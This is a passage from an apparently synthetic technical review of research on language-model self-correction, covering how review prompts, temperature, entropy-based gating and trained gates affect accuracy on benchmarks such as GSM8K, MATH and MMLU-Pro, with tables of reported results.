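| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The key reduces h to zero, so even poor review can't lower accuracy. On CommonSenseQA, guessing would do nearly as well as GPT-3.5's review. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the five-option questions wrong. Two random guesses among the other four options would fix half of those errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

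Without the answer key, GPT-4's first round of review on GSM8K reduced the number of right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. Reitich shows that GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to correct, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. It therefore made at least 4.2% of its right answers wrong, and correcting all nine wrong answers would have offset a loss of only 4.7%.

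Reviewing also uses model calls that could instead generate more answers for a majority vote. One round uses three calls and two rounds use five. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with a related method, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's answers. With nine responses per question for each method, the debate got 83.0% of GSM8K problems right, while majority voting got 88.2%.

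A weak first prompt can also make review look useful. On a task of writing text that includes a given list of concepts, Self-Refine raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but its review prompt explained the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### How much the prompt explains

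Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that leading prompts and random sampling had caused much of the loss. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When told to find problems with its answer and improve it, the model switches to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

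Their argument about sampling concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If the model calls an answer correct with probability q at temperature 1, then at temperature T that probability is

q^(1/T) / [q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)].

With q = 0.6, the model calls the answer wrong 40% of the time at temperature 1, 31% of the time at 0.5, and almost never as the temperature approaches zero. A low temperature therefore keeps answers that the model only slightly favours, whether they are right or wrong, as does a majority vote over repeated verdicts.

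With neutral prompts and a temperature of zero, reviewing its answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.92% to 76.00% when it gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% when the prompt asked for the reasons first. Huang and colleagues had found that the same model's accuracy fell by almost 38 points after one round of review. The reply therefore explains most of that loss, but the larger gain was only about seven questions out of 1,221.

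Huang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 review their own answers at a temperature of zero, with a prompt stating that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. After one round on GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy had fallen by 3.5 points and Llama 2's by 18.5. With a simpler request to verify the answer, GPT-4-Turbo lost only 0.5 points, or one question. Llama 2 lost 4 points in the first round with that prompt and another 16.5 in the second.

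Zhang compared five review prompts on BoolQ, using 11 models and keeping their first answers the same. All five prompts lowered accuracy on average, the neutral one by the least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change led models to correct more wrong answers but spoil even more right ones. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already reported the same trade-off. Changing the prompt or its examples made models better at either keeping right answers or fixing wrong ones, but worse at the other.

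### False criticism

In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave college-level materials science problems to five models that don't write long reasoning before answering, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered, looked for problems in its answer and revised it. The reviews made 342 answers worse and improved 233, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

These models were right about 67% of the time without a review. If their first answers here were equally accurate, the reviews made about 10% of the right answers wrong and corrected about 14% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a review would raise accuracy only for a model with an initial accuracy below about 58%.

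In 69.6% of the harmful flips, the model reported an error that wasn't there and changed the answer to fix it. Unnecessary changes to rounding or precision accounted for another 8.7%. In 56.1% of the cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model just repeated it. Like a poor yes-or-no checker, the reviews rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones.

The net loss was 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The model gets more easy questions right at first, so there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. We would therefore expect this pattern even if the reviews were equally good at every difficulty.

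About a quarter of the successful repairs corrected a calculation, which a program can do more reliably. When the models wrote Python code and based their answers on its output, accuracy rose for four of the five models and fell by 0.1 points for GPT-4.1. Self-correction lowered accuracy for four of the five.

### Detecting, locating and correcting

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three abilities that a review may need: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error and correcting it. Three models answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and then reviewed only the answers they had got wrong. In one condition, the prompt included, as a hint, the model's own guess about which step contained the error.

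| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers | Detected as wrong | Corrected without hint | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

The models' success at detecting errors did not match their success at correcting them. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as incorrect, but corrected 43 of the 148 in a separate test. It probably corrected many of these by solving the problem again, without first finding the mistake. GPT-3.5 detected far more errors, but it may just tend to reject answers, since Li didn't test how often it would reject correct ones. These two models corrected fewer answers with the hints, perhaps because they often picked the wrong step. DeepSeek corrected three more with hints, although Li writes in the summary that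 hints hurt all three models.

Li describes an *accuracy-correction paradox*, in which the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7% compared with 26.8% and 29.1% for the others. The proposed explanation is that strong models rarely make arithmetic mistakes, so their remaining errors are mostly misreadings and faulty logic, which are harder to fix.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence is limited. With only 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two rates. The models also classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22% are consistent with nine errors but not 30.

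A strong model has less to gain from review even if the paradox isn't real. Spoiling just 1.1% of DeepSeek's 470 right answers would cancel out its five repairs, while review would have to spoil 13.6% of GPT-3.5's 332 right answers to cancel out its 45 repairs.

Up to three rounds of checking and solving again raised GPT-3.5's correction rate to 67.9% and Claude 3 Haiku's to 60.8%. But the review covered only answers already marked wrong using the answer key, so these figures resemble the gains that Huang and colleagues criticized.

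### Recovering from planted errors

Researchers can also test self-correction by planting an error while a model is still working on its answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model then inserted a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the first model continued from there.

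DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was right on 89.3% of GSM8K problems after a planted error, compared with 96.4% without one. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Some solutions included an explicit correction. In one, Llama continued from a planted overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then noted that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculated.

QwQ, another reasoning model, was right 66.4% of the time when it had written the beginning itself, but only 24.0% of the time when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's tendency to re-examine its work depends on a familiar writing style.

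Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that a model can recover from a mistake without writing a correction. They planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning that models write before their final answers. Three models derived from R1 gave the right final answer on 55–78% of GSM8K problems even though their written reasoning had reached the wrong result. The models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. The pattern also appeared on problems that had never been public, so the models weren't simply recalling answers.

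Phan and colleagues then compared the models' activations in runs with and without a planted error. Shifting a model's activations in the direction of the average difference made it better at identifying mistakes.

Recovery was much less common when the models made the errors themselves. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the models reached a right answer after wrong reasoning in 0.2% to 1.9% of all cases, or about 5% to 11% of the cases with wrong reasoning. Like the invented basketball scores, planted errors are probably easier to spot than a model's own, so these tests may overstate how well it corrects itself.

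### Revising every candidate before a vote

Voting can limit the harm from bad revisions, since spoiling one candidate seldom changes the most common answer. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sample eight candidates and put each through four rounds of revision. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticizes it and then corrects it. The most common answer among the revised candidates is then chosen. The table compares this method with a plain vote and with a version that leaves out the criticism.

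| Model | Benchmark | Plain vote | Revised without criticism | Revised with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | OlympiadBench | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AMC | 17.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

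Criticism helped in all six rows. When we include two years of AIME, it helped in nine of ten comparisons and tied in the other. But its contribution was small. On MATH, the smaller model gained 26.2 points from rewriting alone and only 2.4 more from criticism. Such a large gain from rewriting suggests that many first attempts were unfinished or badly formatted, the problem *The Calibration Floor* describes.

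The comparison with voting is also uneven, because revising eight candidates four times takes 96 calls on top of the original eight, while the plain vote uses only eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their results show that revision can improve a fixed set of candidates, but a vote over many more samples might have gained as much.

### Tasks and feedback that favour revision

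Recent models benefit most from revision when a task has explicit conditions to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at a temperature of zero and without outside feedback. In one task, SAT, the model has to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. As with Sudoku, checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

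The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Repairs and harmful flips are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Task | Before | Repairs | Harmful flips | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
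| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SAT | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

On SAT, none of the five models changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong, and all five improved significantly. Elsewhere, repairs and harmful flips often nearly cancelled out. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures on Humanity's Last Exam correspond to 17 repairs and 15 harmful flips among 161 questions. Among BBEH's problem types, revision helped more on those whose answers two other language models rated as easier to check (rank correlation 0.65).

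Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after revision in Codenames, a game where a one-word clue must point to several target words. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so the review hardly distinguished good clues from bad ones. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over the same number of calls, so it is unclear whether revision was the best use of the extra computation.

Models can correct more of their wrong answers when the error is explained than when they are told only that the answer is wrong. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, gave models a second chance at questions about cause and effect that they had answered wrongly. When the prompt didn't explain the error, GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of these answers and GPT-4 Turbo 31.4%. When the prompt described the flaw in their reasoning, such as an overlooked common cause, they corrected 77.6%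 and 90.5%.

The other four models corrected about 90% or more of the wrong answers without an explanation. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because none of the initial answers were right, so a model that always accepts criticism wasn't penalized. The specific criticism also drew on benchmark information that a model reviewing its own work wouldn't have. In a separate test, Chang and Geng found that authoritative criticism did more harm than good for GPT-3.5 and a Gemini model.

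Running tests on a program gives the model outside feedback, which can keep it from breaking code that already works. But faulty tests can reject correct code. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a method that generates tests from reference programs and discards the tests from any program with a reliability score below 0.95. This greatly reduced the number of correct programs that triggered needless corrections. With GPT-5.2, accuracy never fell in the early rounds and kept rising in later ones. With a competing method, ConTested, accuracy stayed below what the model achieved without any correction.

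A model may still fail to correct its errors when it gets good feedback. In *CCTU* (2026), models had to use software tools while obeying many constraints, and received detailed feedback on their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%.

### Training a model to revise

The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier work in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those with answers that a model can check in parts. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

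SCoRe (2024) uses reinforcement learning over several turns to train a model to correct itself. ReVISE (2025) trains a model to verify its own answer and decide whether to stop or revise. Learning when to stop matters because a model that revises everything risks making any of its right answers wrong. The training described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* has the same aim and rewards a model for assessing its own proofs accurately.

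Training can go wrong if it rewards correction for its own sake. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compared several trained methods on MATH and GSM8K and found that some with frequent self-corrections had lower final accuracy. The method it proposes made fewer corrections, mainly on harder problems where the original reasoning was likely to fail, and was more accurate overall.

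## Choosing which questions to review

Harmful flips do the most damage when nearly all the answers are already right. An obvious remedy is to leave confident answers alone and review only the doubtful ones. A program that does this is called a *gate*. With entropy as the measure of doubt, it has four steps:

1. The model answers the question once.
2. The program computes an entropy for that answer, such as its mean token entropy.
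3. If the entropy is at or below a threshold, the program returns the answer unchanged.
4. If the entropy is above the threshold, the model reviews the answer and the program returns the result.

The threshold determines how many tokens the reviews use and how many wrong answers they cover. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 answers are right, and a review repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, so reviewing all 100 lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The table shows what could happen if wrong answers tend to have higher entropy and the program reviews the highest-entropy answers first.

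| Answers reviewed | Wrong answers among them | Repairs | Harmful flips | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | +1.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.6 | +1.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

Lowering the threshold catches more errors, but most of the extra answers reviewed are right. By the earlier break-even rule, a review improves expected accuracy here only if the answer's chance of being wrong is above 14%. Going from 10 reviews to 20 adds ten answers, of which two are wrong (20%), so it improves accuracy. Going from 20 to 50 adds 30 answers, of which only two are wrong (7%), so it uses more tokens and lowers accuracy.

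This assumes that the model can repair the errors it reviews. High entropy may just mean that a question is hard, that the model lacks a fact, or that the answer could be worded in several ways. If the model repaired only 5% of the wrong answers among the 20, it would make 0.4 repairs and 0.6 harmful flips, and the gate would lower accuracy even though the 20 included eight of the ten errors. Confident errors are a separate problem because they are never reviewed.

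### Does entropy find repairable errors?

*REWIND* (2026) gives some reason to think so. Across repeated solutions to 500 MATH problems, mean token entropy distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746. Among questions with both correct and wrong solutions, the wrong ones had higher average entropy 88% of the time. Single solutions would overlap more, since this figure compares averages over several solutions. After grouping questions by how often the model solved them, the paper suggests that higher entropy may mark errors that another attempt would fix.

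Entropy worked less well for counting objects in images. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), using output entropy to trigger self-correction lowered accuracy on two of four datasets. Triggering it with a detector trained to spot errors from the model's internal activations raised accuracy on all four, by as much as 16.24 points. The model could evidently correct many of its errors, but entropy was a poor indicator of which answers were wrong.

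### Entropy gates on exam questions and mathematics

The largest reported gain is in *Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026), which tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. A program flagged a question if the entropy of the option probabilities was too high or the top option's probability was too low. The model then received each flagged question again, with its previous answer, a note that the answer had shown high entropy, and an instruction to discard that answer and solve the problem from scratch.

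The gate flagged 7,347 questions, or 61%. The second attempt corrected 2,912 wrong answers (a repair rate of 69%) and made 107 right answers wrong (a harmful-flip rate of 3.4%). Overall accuracy rose from 60.72% to 84.03%. Reviewing every question gave 84.35%, so the gate kept nearly all of the gain with 1.61 calls per question instead of two. Reviewing the confident answers did no net harm, so the gate saved computation here but didn't prevent a loss in accuracy.

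Sun also ran a prompt-only control that gave the model the review instruction in its first and only call. Accuracy was below the ordinary baseline, although Sun gives no figure, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the control told the model to discard an answer it had never given, which may have confused it. The control also can't show that the entropy signal matters to the second attempt, because reviewing every answer worked just as well.

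The baseline looks suspect. First attempts were right on 14.4% of history questions and 16.3% of law questions, when guessing would get 10%. Second attempts raised these figures to 74.5% and 66.3%. A model that can answer that many history questions shouldn't score close to chance on its first try, so many first answers were probably cut short or misread. Some of the gain may be the kind that *The Calibration Floor* warns about, where a review only makes the answer readable.

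The entropy in this experiment also seems to have contained no information beyond the top option's probability. For right answers, the average and spread of the entropy match those of the chosen option's negative log-probability to six decimal places, although the two measures would normally differ.

Changing the thresholds had little effect on accuracy. Across 16 pairs of thresholds, the share of questions reviewed ranged from 52.8% to 76.3%, but final accuracy ranged only from 83.69% to 84.34%. Accuracy varied by 0.2 points even among the ten runs that reviewed 61.06% of the questions, so the best setting can't be identified with much confidence. Sun chose the range of thresholds after looking at results on the same questions, and acknowledges that this can bias the choice.

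Other models gained far less on the same benchmark:

| Model | Share reviewed | Accuracy of answers not reviewed | Reviewed answers, before | Reviewed answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 61.1% | 89.1% | 42.6% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner | 21.0% | 87.7% | 31.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.2% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 57.5% | 80.4% | 73.4% | 74.9% |

For Qwen3-30B, the answers the gate flagged were only seven points less accurate than the rest, and a second attempt barely improved them. Sun suggests that high entropy in the Qwen models may reflect real ambiguity in the questions. Overall, the two Qwen models gained 0.9 and 1.1 points, and the DeepSeek reasoning model gained 2.7. On the older and easier MMLU benchmark, DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 91.13% to 91.18%, a gain of about seven questions out of 14,042.

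d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, set the threshold by rank. They took the 20% of questions with the highest entropy on the first attempt and queried the model again with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider." They report a gain of 8.41 points on 500 MATH problems, and smaller gains on cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Their main model was small and solved only about a third of the MATH problems, which left plenty of errors to repair. A rank threshold also avoids choosing a new entropy cut-off for each model, but it always reviews a fifth of the answers, even if nearly all of them are right.

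Another design, *Entropy-Guided Loop* (Correa and de Matos, 2025), gives the model a list of the uncertain tokens in its answer, with their alternatives, when it reviews that answer. The program triggers a review if perplexity is above 1.4, any token's entropy is above 1.5 nats, or at least three tokens have low probability. It triggered reviews for about 31% of answers, and human-rated quality rose from 78.3% to 94.7% of the quality of a reasoning model. The test used a small, hand-picked set of questions, many open-ended, so it is weak evidence about correctness. The third trigger also depends on answer length. If 1% of tokens have low probability, a 300-token answer will usually contain about three.

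### Training a gate on the results of reviews

A program can learn to predict directly which answers a review will correct. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer 2,000 MATH training problems and then review every answer. They trained programs, called gates, to predict whether the review would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and chose the threshold for review that gave the highest final accuracy on problems held back from training. The gates use the problem, the attempt, and details such as the attempt's length and whether it hit the token limit, but not entropy.

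During the review, the model is asked to run at least two checks suited to the answer, such as substituting it back into the problem or solving the problem another way, and to keep the answer if every check passes. Dip and colleagues compared this targeted review with letting the model continue reasoning, and with giving the first attempt 8,192 tokens instead of 4,096. The table reports harmful flips as a percentage of all questions.

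| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Harmful flips | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | No review | 59.0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| MATH | Targeted check on every answer | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| MATH | Gate, then more reasoning | 73.6% | 1.7% | 7,064 |
| MATH | Gate, then targeted check | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| MATH | Longer first attempt | 76.0% | 0% | 5,124 |
| GSM8K | No review | 93.4% | 0% | 1,180 |
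| GSM8K | Targeted check on every answer | 93.4% | 1.3% | 2,932 |
| GSM8K | Gate, then targeted check | 94.5% | 0% | 1,335 |
| GSM8K | Longer first attempt | 94.5% | 0% | 1,157 |

On MATH, the targeted check was 2.7 points more accurate than more reasoning with almost the same number of tokens. The gate more than halved harmful flips compared with checking everything, though its 0.8-point lead in accuracy could be due to chance. But the longer first attempt matched the gate on both benchmarks with fewer tokens, so Dip and colleagues recommend tuning the first attempt's token limit before adding a gate.

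The reason is that the gate mostly detected unfinished attempts. On MATH, 45% of first attempts ran out of tokens before finishing, and only 12% of those were right, compared with 98% of the attempts that finished. On GSM8K, review raised accuracy on the 38 unfinished attempts from 15.8% to 52.6%. Those 14 additional right answers account for the whole gain. Reviewing all the finished GSM8K attempts lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%.

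These results also show that a problem's difficulty is distinct from whether review can repair the answer. An unfinished answer to an easy problem is often a better candidate for review than a finished answer to a hard one. On MATH, a rule based on estimated difficulty sent 91.4% of the answers to review and reached 74.9%, while a simple gate based mainly on the state of the attempt reviewed 45.0% and reached 75.9%.

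On CommonsenseQA, applying the targeted check to every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3% and changed 5.9% of the answers from correct to incorrect. A majority vote over five samples raised accuracy to 78.4% but used about five times as many tokens as a single answer.

*BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) extends the choice to three options for questions about company financial reports. The program can keep the answer, have the same model check it lightly for obvious slips such as copying the wrong value, or have the model check it fully. In the full check, the model solves the problem again without seeing its earlier answer, a calculator does the arithmetic, and the program compares the results.

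They ran all three options on the training questions and labelled each with the one that had the highest value of

correctness − λ × cost,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ sets how much accuracy the program will give up to save tokens. Suppose the three options cost 1, 1.5 and 3 units in total, and only the full check fixes a certain error. With λ = 0.1, the full check scores 0.7 and keeping the answer scores −0.1, so the label is "full check". With λ = 0.6, the scores are −0.8 and −0.6, so the label is "keep". An error that neither check can fix always gets the label "keep", which builds the need for repairable errors into the training.

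A small classifier then learned to predict the label from the question, the tables and the first answer, including the model's stated confidence and signs of a possible error, such as an answer in dollars when the question asked for a percentage. Jenq and Shen tested 26 values of λ on three sizes of GPT-5.4 and three Qwen models. For all six models, choosing the check for each answer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and tokens than applying one option to every answer. In some cases it matched or beat running the full check on every answer.

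The consistency across six models is encouraging, but the comparison favors the method. Its trade-off curves show only the best test-question results from many trained classifiers. The full check could also use a calculator, which the first attempt could not, and the fixed options did not include a longer first attempt or a vote.

### When doubt triggers a rewrite of code

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) reports that small coding models did worse when they rewrote programs because estimated uncertainty was high. After a model wrote a program, a classifier read the model's internal activations and estimated whether semantic entropy was high. If the estimate was above a threshold, the model rewrote the program with random sampling, up to five attempts, until the estimate fell below the threshold. If it never did, the method returned the attempt with the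 lowest estimate. A second method kept rewriting until the program passed its tests.

The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on 31 short Python tasks from HumanEval and 155 tasks from the harder BigCodeBench.

| Model | HumanEval, by uncertainty | HumanEval, by tests | BigCodeBench, by uncertainty | BigCodeBench, by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −9.7 | +6.5 | −3.2 | +9.7 |
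| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −3.2 | +6.5 | −3.9 | +7.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −3.2 | +25.8 | +5.8 | +20.0 |

Rewriting by uncertainty lowered accuracy in every HumanEval configuration and in five of the six configurations overall. Rakasi and colleagues attribute this to a signal too weak to distinguish repairable failures from good programs that looked uncertain, so random rewrites often replaced correct code. On HumanEval, the classifier's correlation with correctness ranged from −0.20 to −0.48, and mean token entropy did no better, at −0.22 to −0.42. The uncertainty gate didn't save time on HumanEval either. It took more than four times as long as a single attempt, while rewriting by tests took 1.9 to 4.4 times as long.

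The samples are too small to establish how harmful the method is. One HumanEval problem is worth 3.2 points, so the three losses there were three problems, one problem and one problem. On BigCodeBench, one model lost five problems, another lost six and the third gained nine. The results show that rewriting by uncertainty brought no dependable benefit, but they are probably weak evidence about much larger models.

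The gains from running tests are also less impressive than they look, because the tests appear to be the same ones that decide the final score. That would give them the same role as the answer key in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A fairer comparison would use one set of tests to guide the rewriting and another to grade the result.

A weak signal can still help if a reliable check follows it. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to decide when to run time-consuming tests, so that a false alarm wastes some time but doesn't change correct code.

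### Sharing one budget across questions

The gates so far decide about each question separately. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, give 100 GSM8K questions a single budget. Qwen3-8B wrote one answer to each, and the aim was to certify as many as possible without rewriting any. There are three checks, in increasing order of cost:

- whether the solution contains a readable final answer
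- whether the model gets the same answer when it solves the problem again
- whether the most common of five new answers agrees

The program can repeat each check. It certifies an answer once the results give statistical confidence that each of the three checks would accept that answer more than half the time.

The cost of reaching that confidence depends heavily on how close the call is. For a check that costs c and accepts the answer with probability μ, it grows in proportion to

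2c / (μ − 0.5)².

With c = 1, an answer that passes 90% of the time scores 12.5, while one that passes 60% of the time scores 200. The algorithm first runs each check a few times, then focuses on the answers that seem to need the least computation to certify.

Spreading a limited budget evenly certified almost no answers, because few had enough evidence. The adaptive method certified easy and medium questions first, and it improved further when it took into account how much of the budget each check used. The adaptive method also ended with the most correct certified answers.

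This is nearly the reverse of an entropy gate, which directs review to the doubtful answers in order to repair errors. This method is meant to confirm as many good answers as possible, and it leaves the rest undecided. Two of its checks also rely on the model's self-consistency, so the method can certify a mistake that the model makes consistently.

### Rechecking inside a single solution

Reasoning models also review their work as they write. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps in four such models' solutions to competition and MATH problems, separating *rechecks*, which test an earlier result, from *rethinks*, which change the approach. About 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

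Long and colleagues then tried to prevent unnecessary rechecks. A small classifier detects the start of a recheck, and the program inserts a sentence stating that the result needs no further checking. One version does this every time. A selective version looks up the 30 most similar rechecks from earlier solutions and intervenes only if more than 80% of those were unnecessary. The table shows average changes across five mathematics benchmarks.

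| Model | Accuracy, all suppressed | Length, all suppressed | Accuracy, some suppressed | Length, some suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11.4% | +0.5 points | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | −2.5 points | −11.0% | −0.9 points | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −12.7% | +0.6 points | −8.9% |

Suppressing every recheck lowered average accuracy for all three models, so the few rechecks that correct something matter. Selective suppression kept most of the saving with little change in accuracy. Its accuracy gains of about half a point are too small to show that rechecks were harmful, especially since results on single benchmarks moved by up to four points in either direction. The saving of "up to 20.3%" in the paper's summary comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH, where the selective version saved 16.8%.

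Reviews after a complete answer also change little. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined eight reasoning models and found that more than 90% of the reviews after a first answer left it unchanged. Usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. This extra reasoning used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Selectively cutting it short saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, so some of it was useful.

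Both studies found that models reflect more on easier problems, where they have fewer errors to fix. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiments, models spontaneously changed direction in about 6% of solutions. These changes usually went with lower accuracy and did not reliably help even when the model was uncertain, as measured by entropy. A second attempt did help when the program triggered it at high entropy, which suggests that an outside rule can choose when to reconsider better than these models do on their own.
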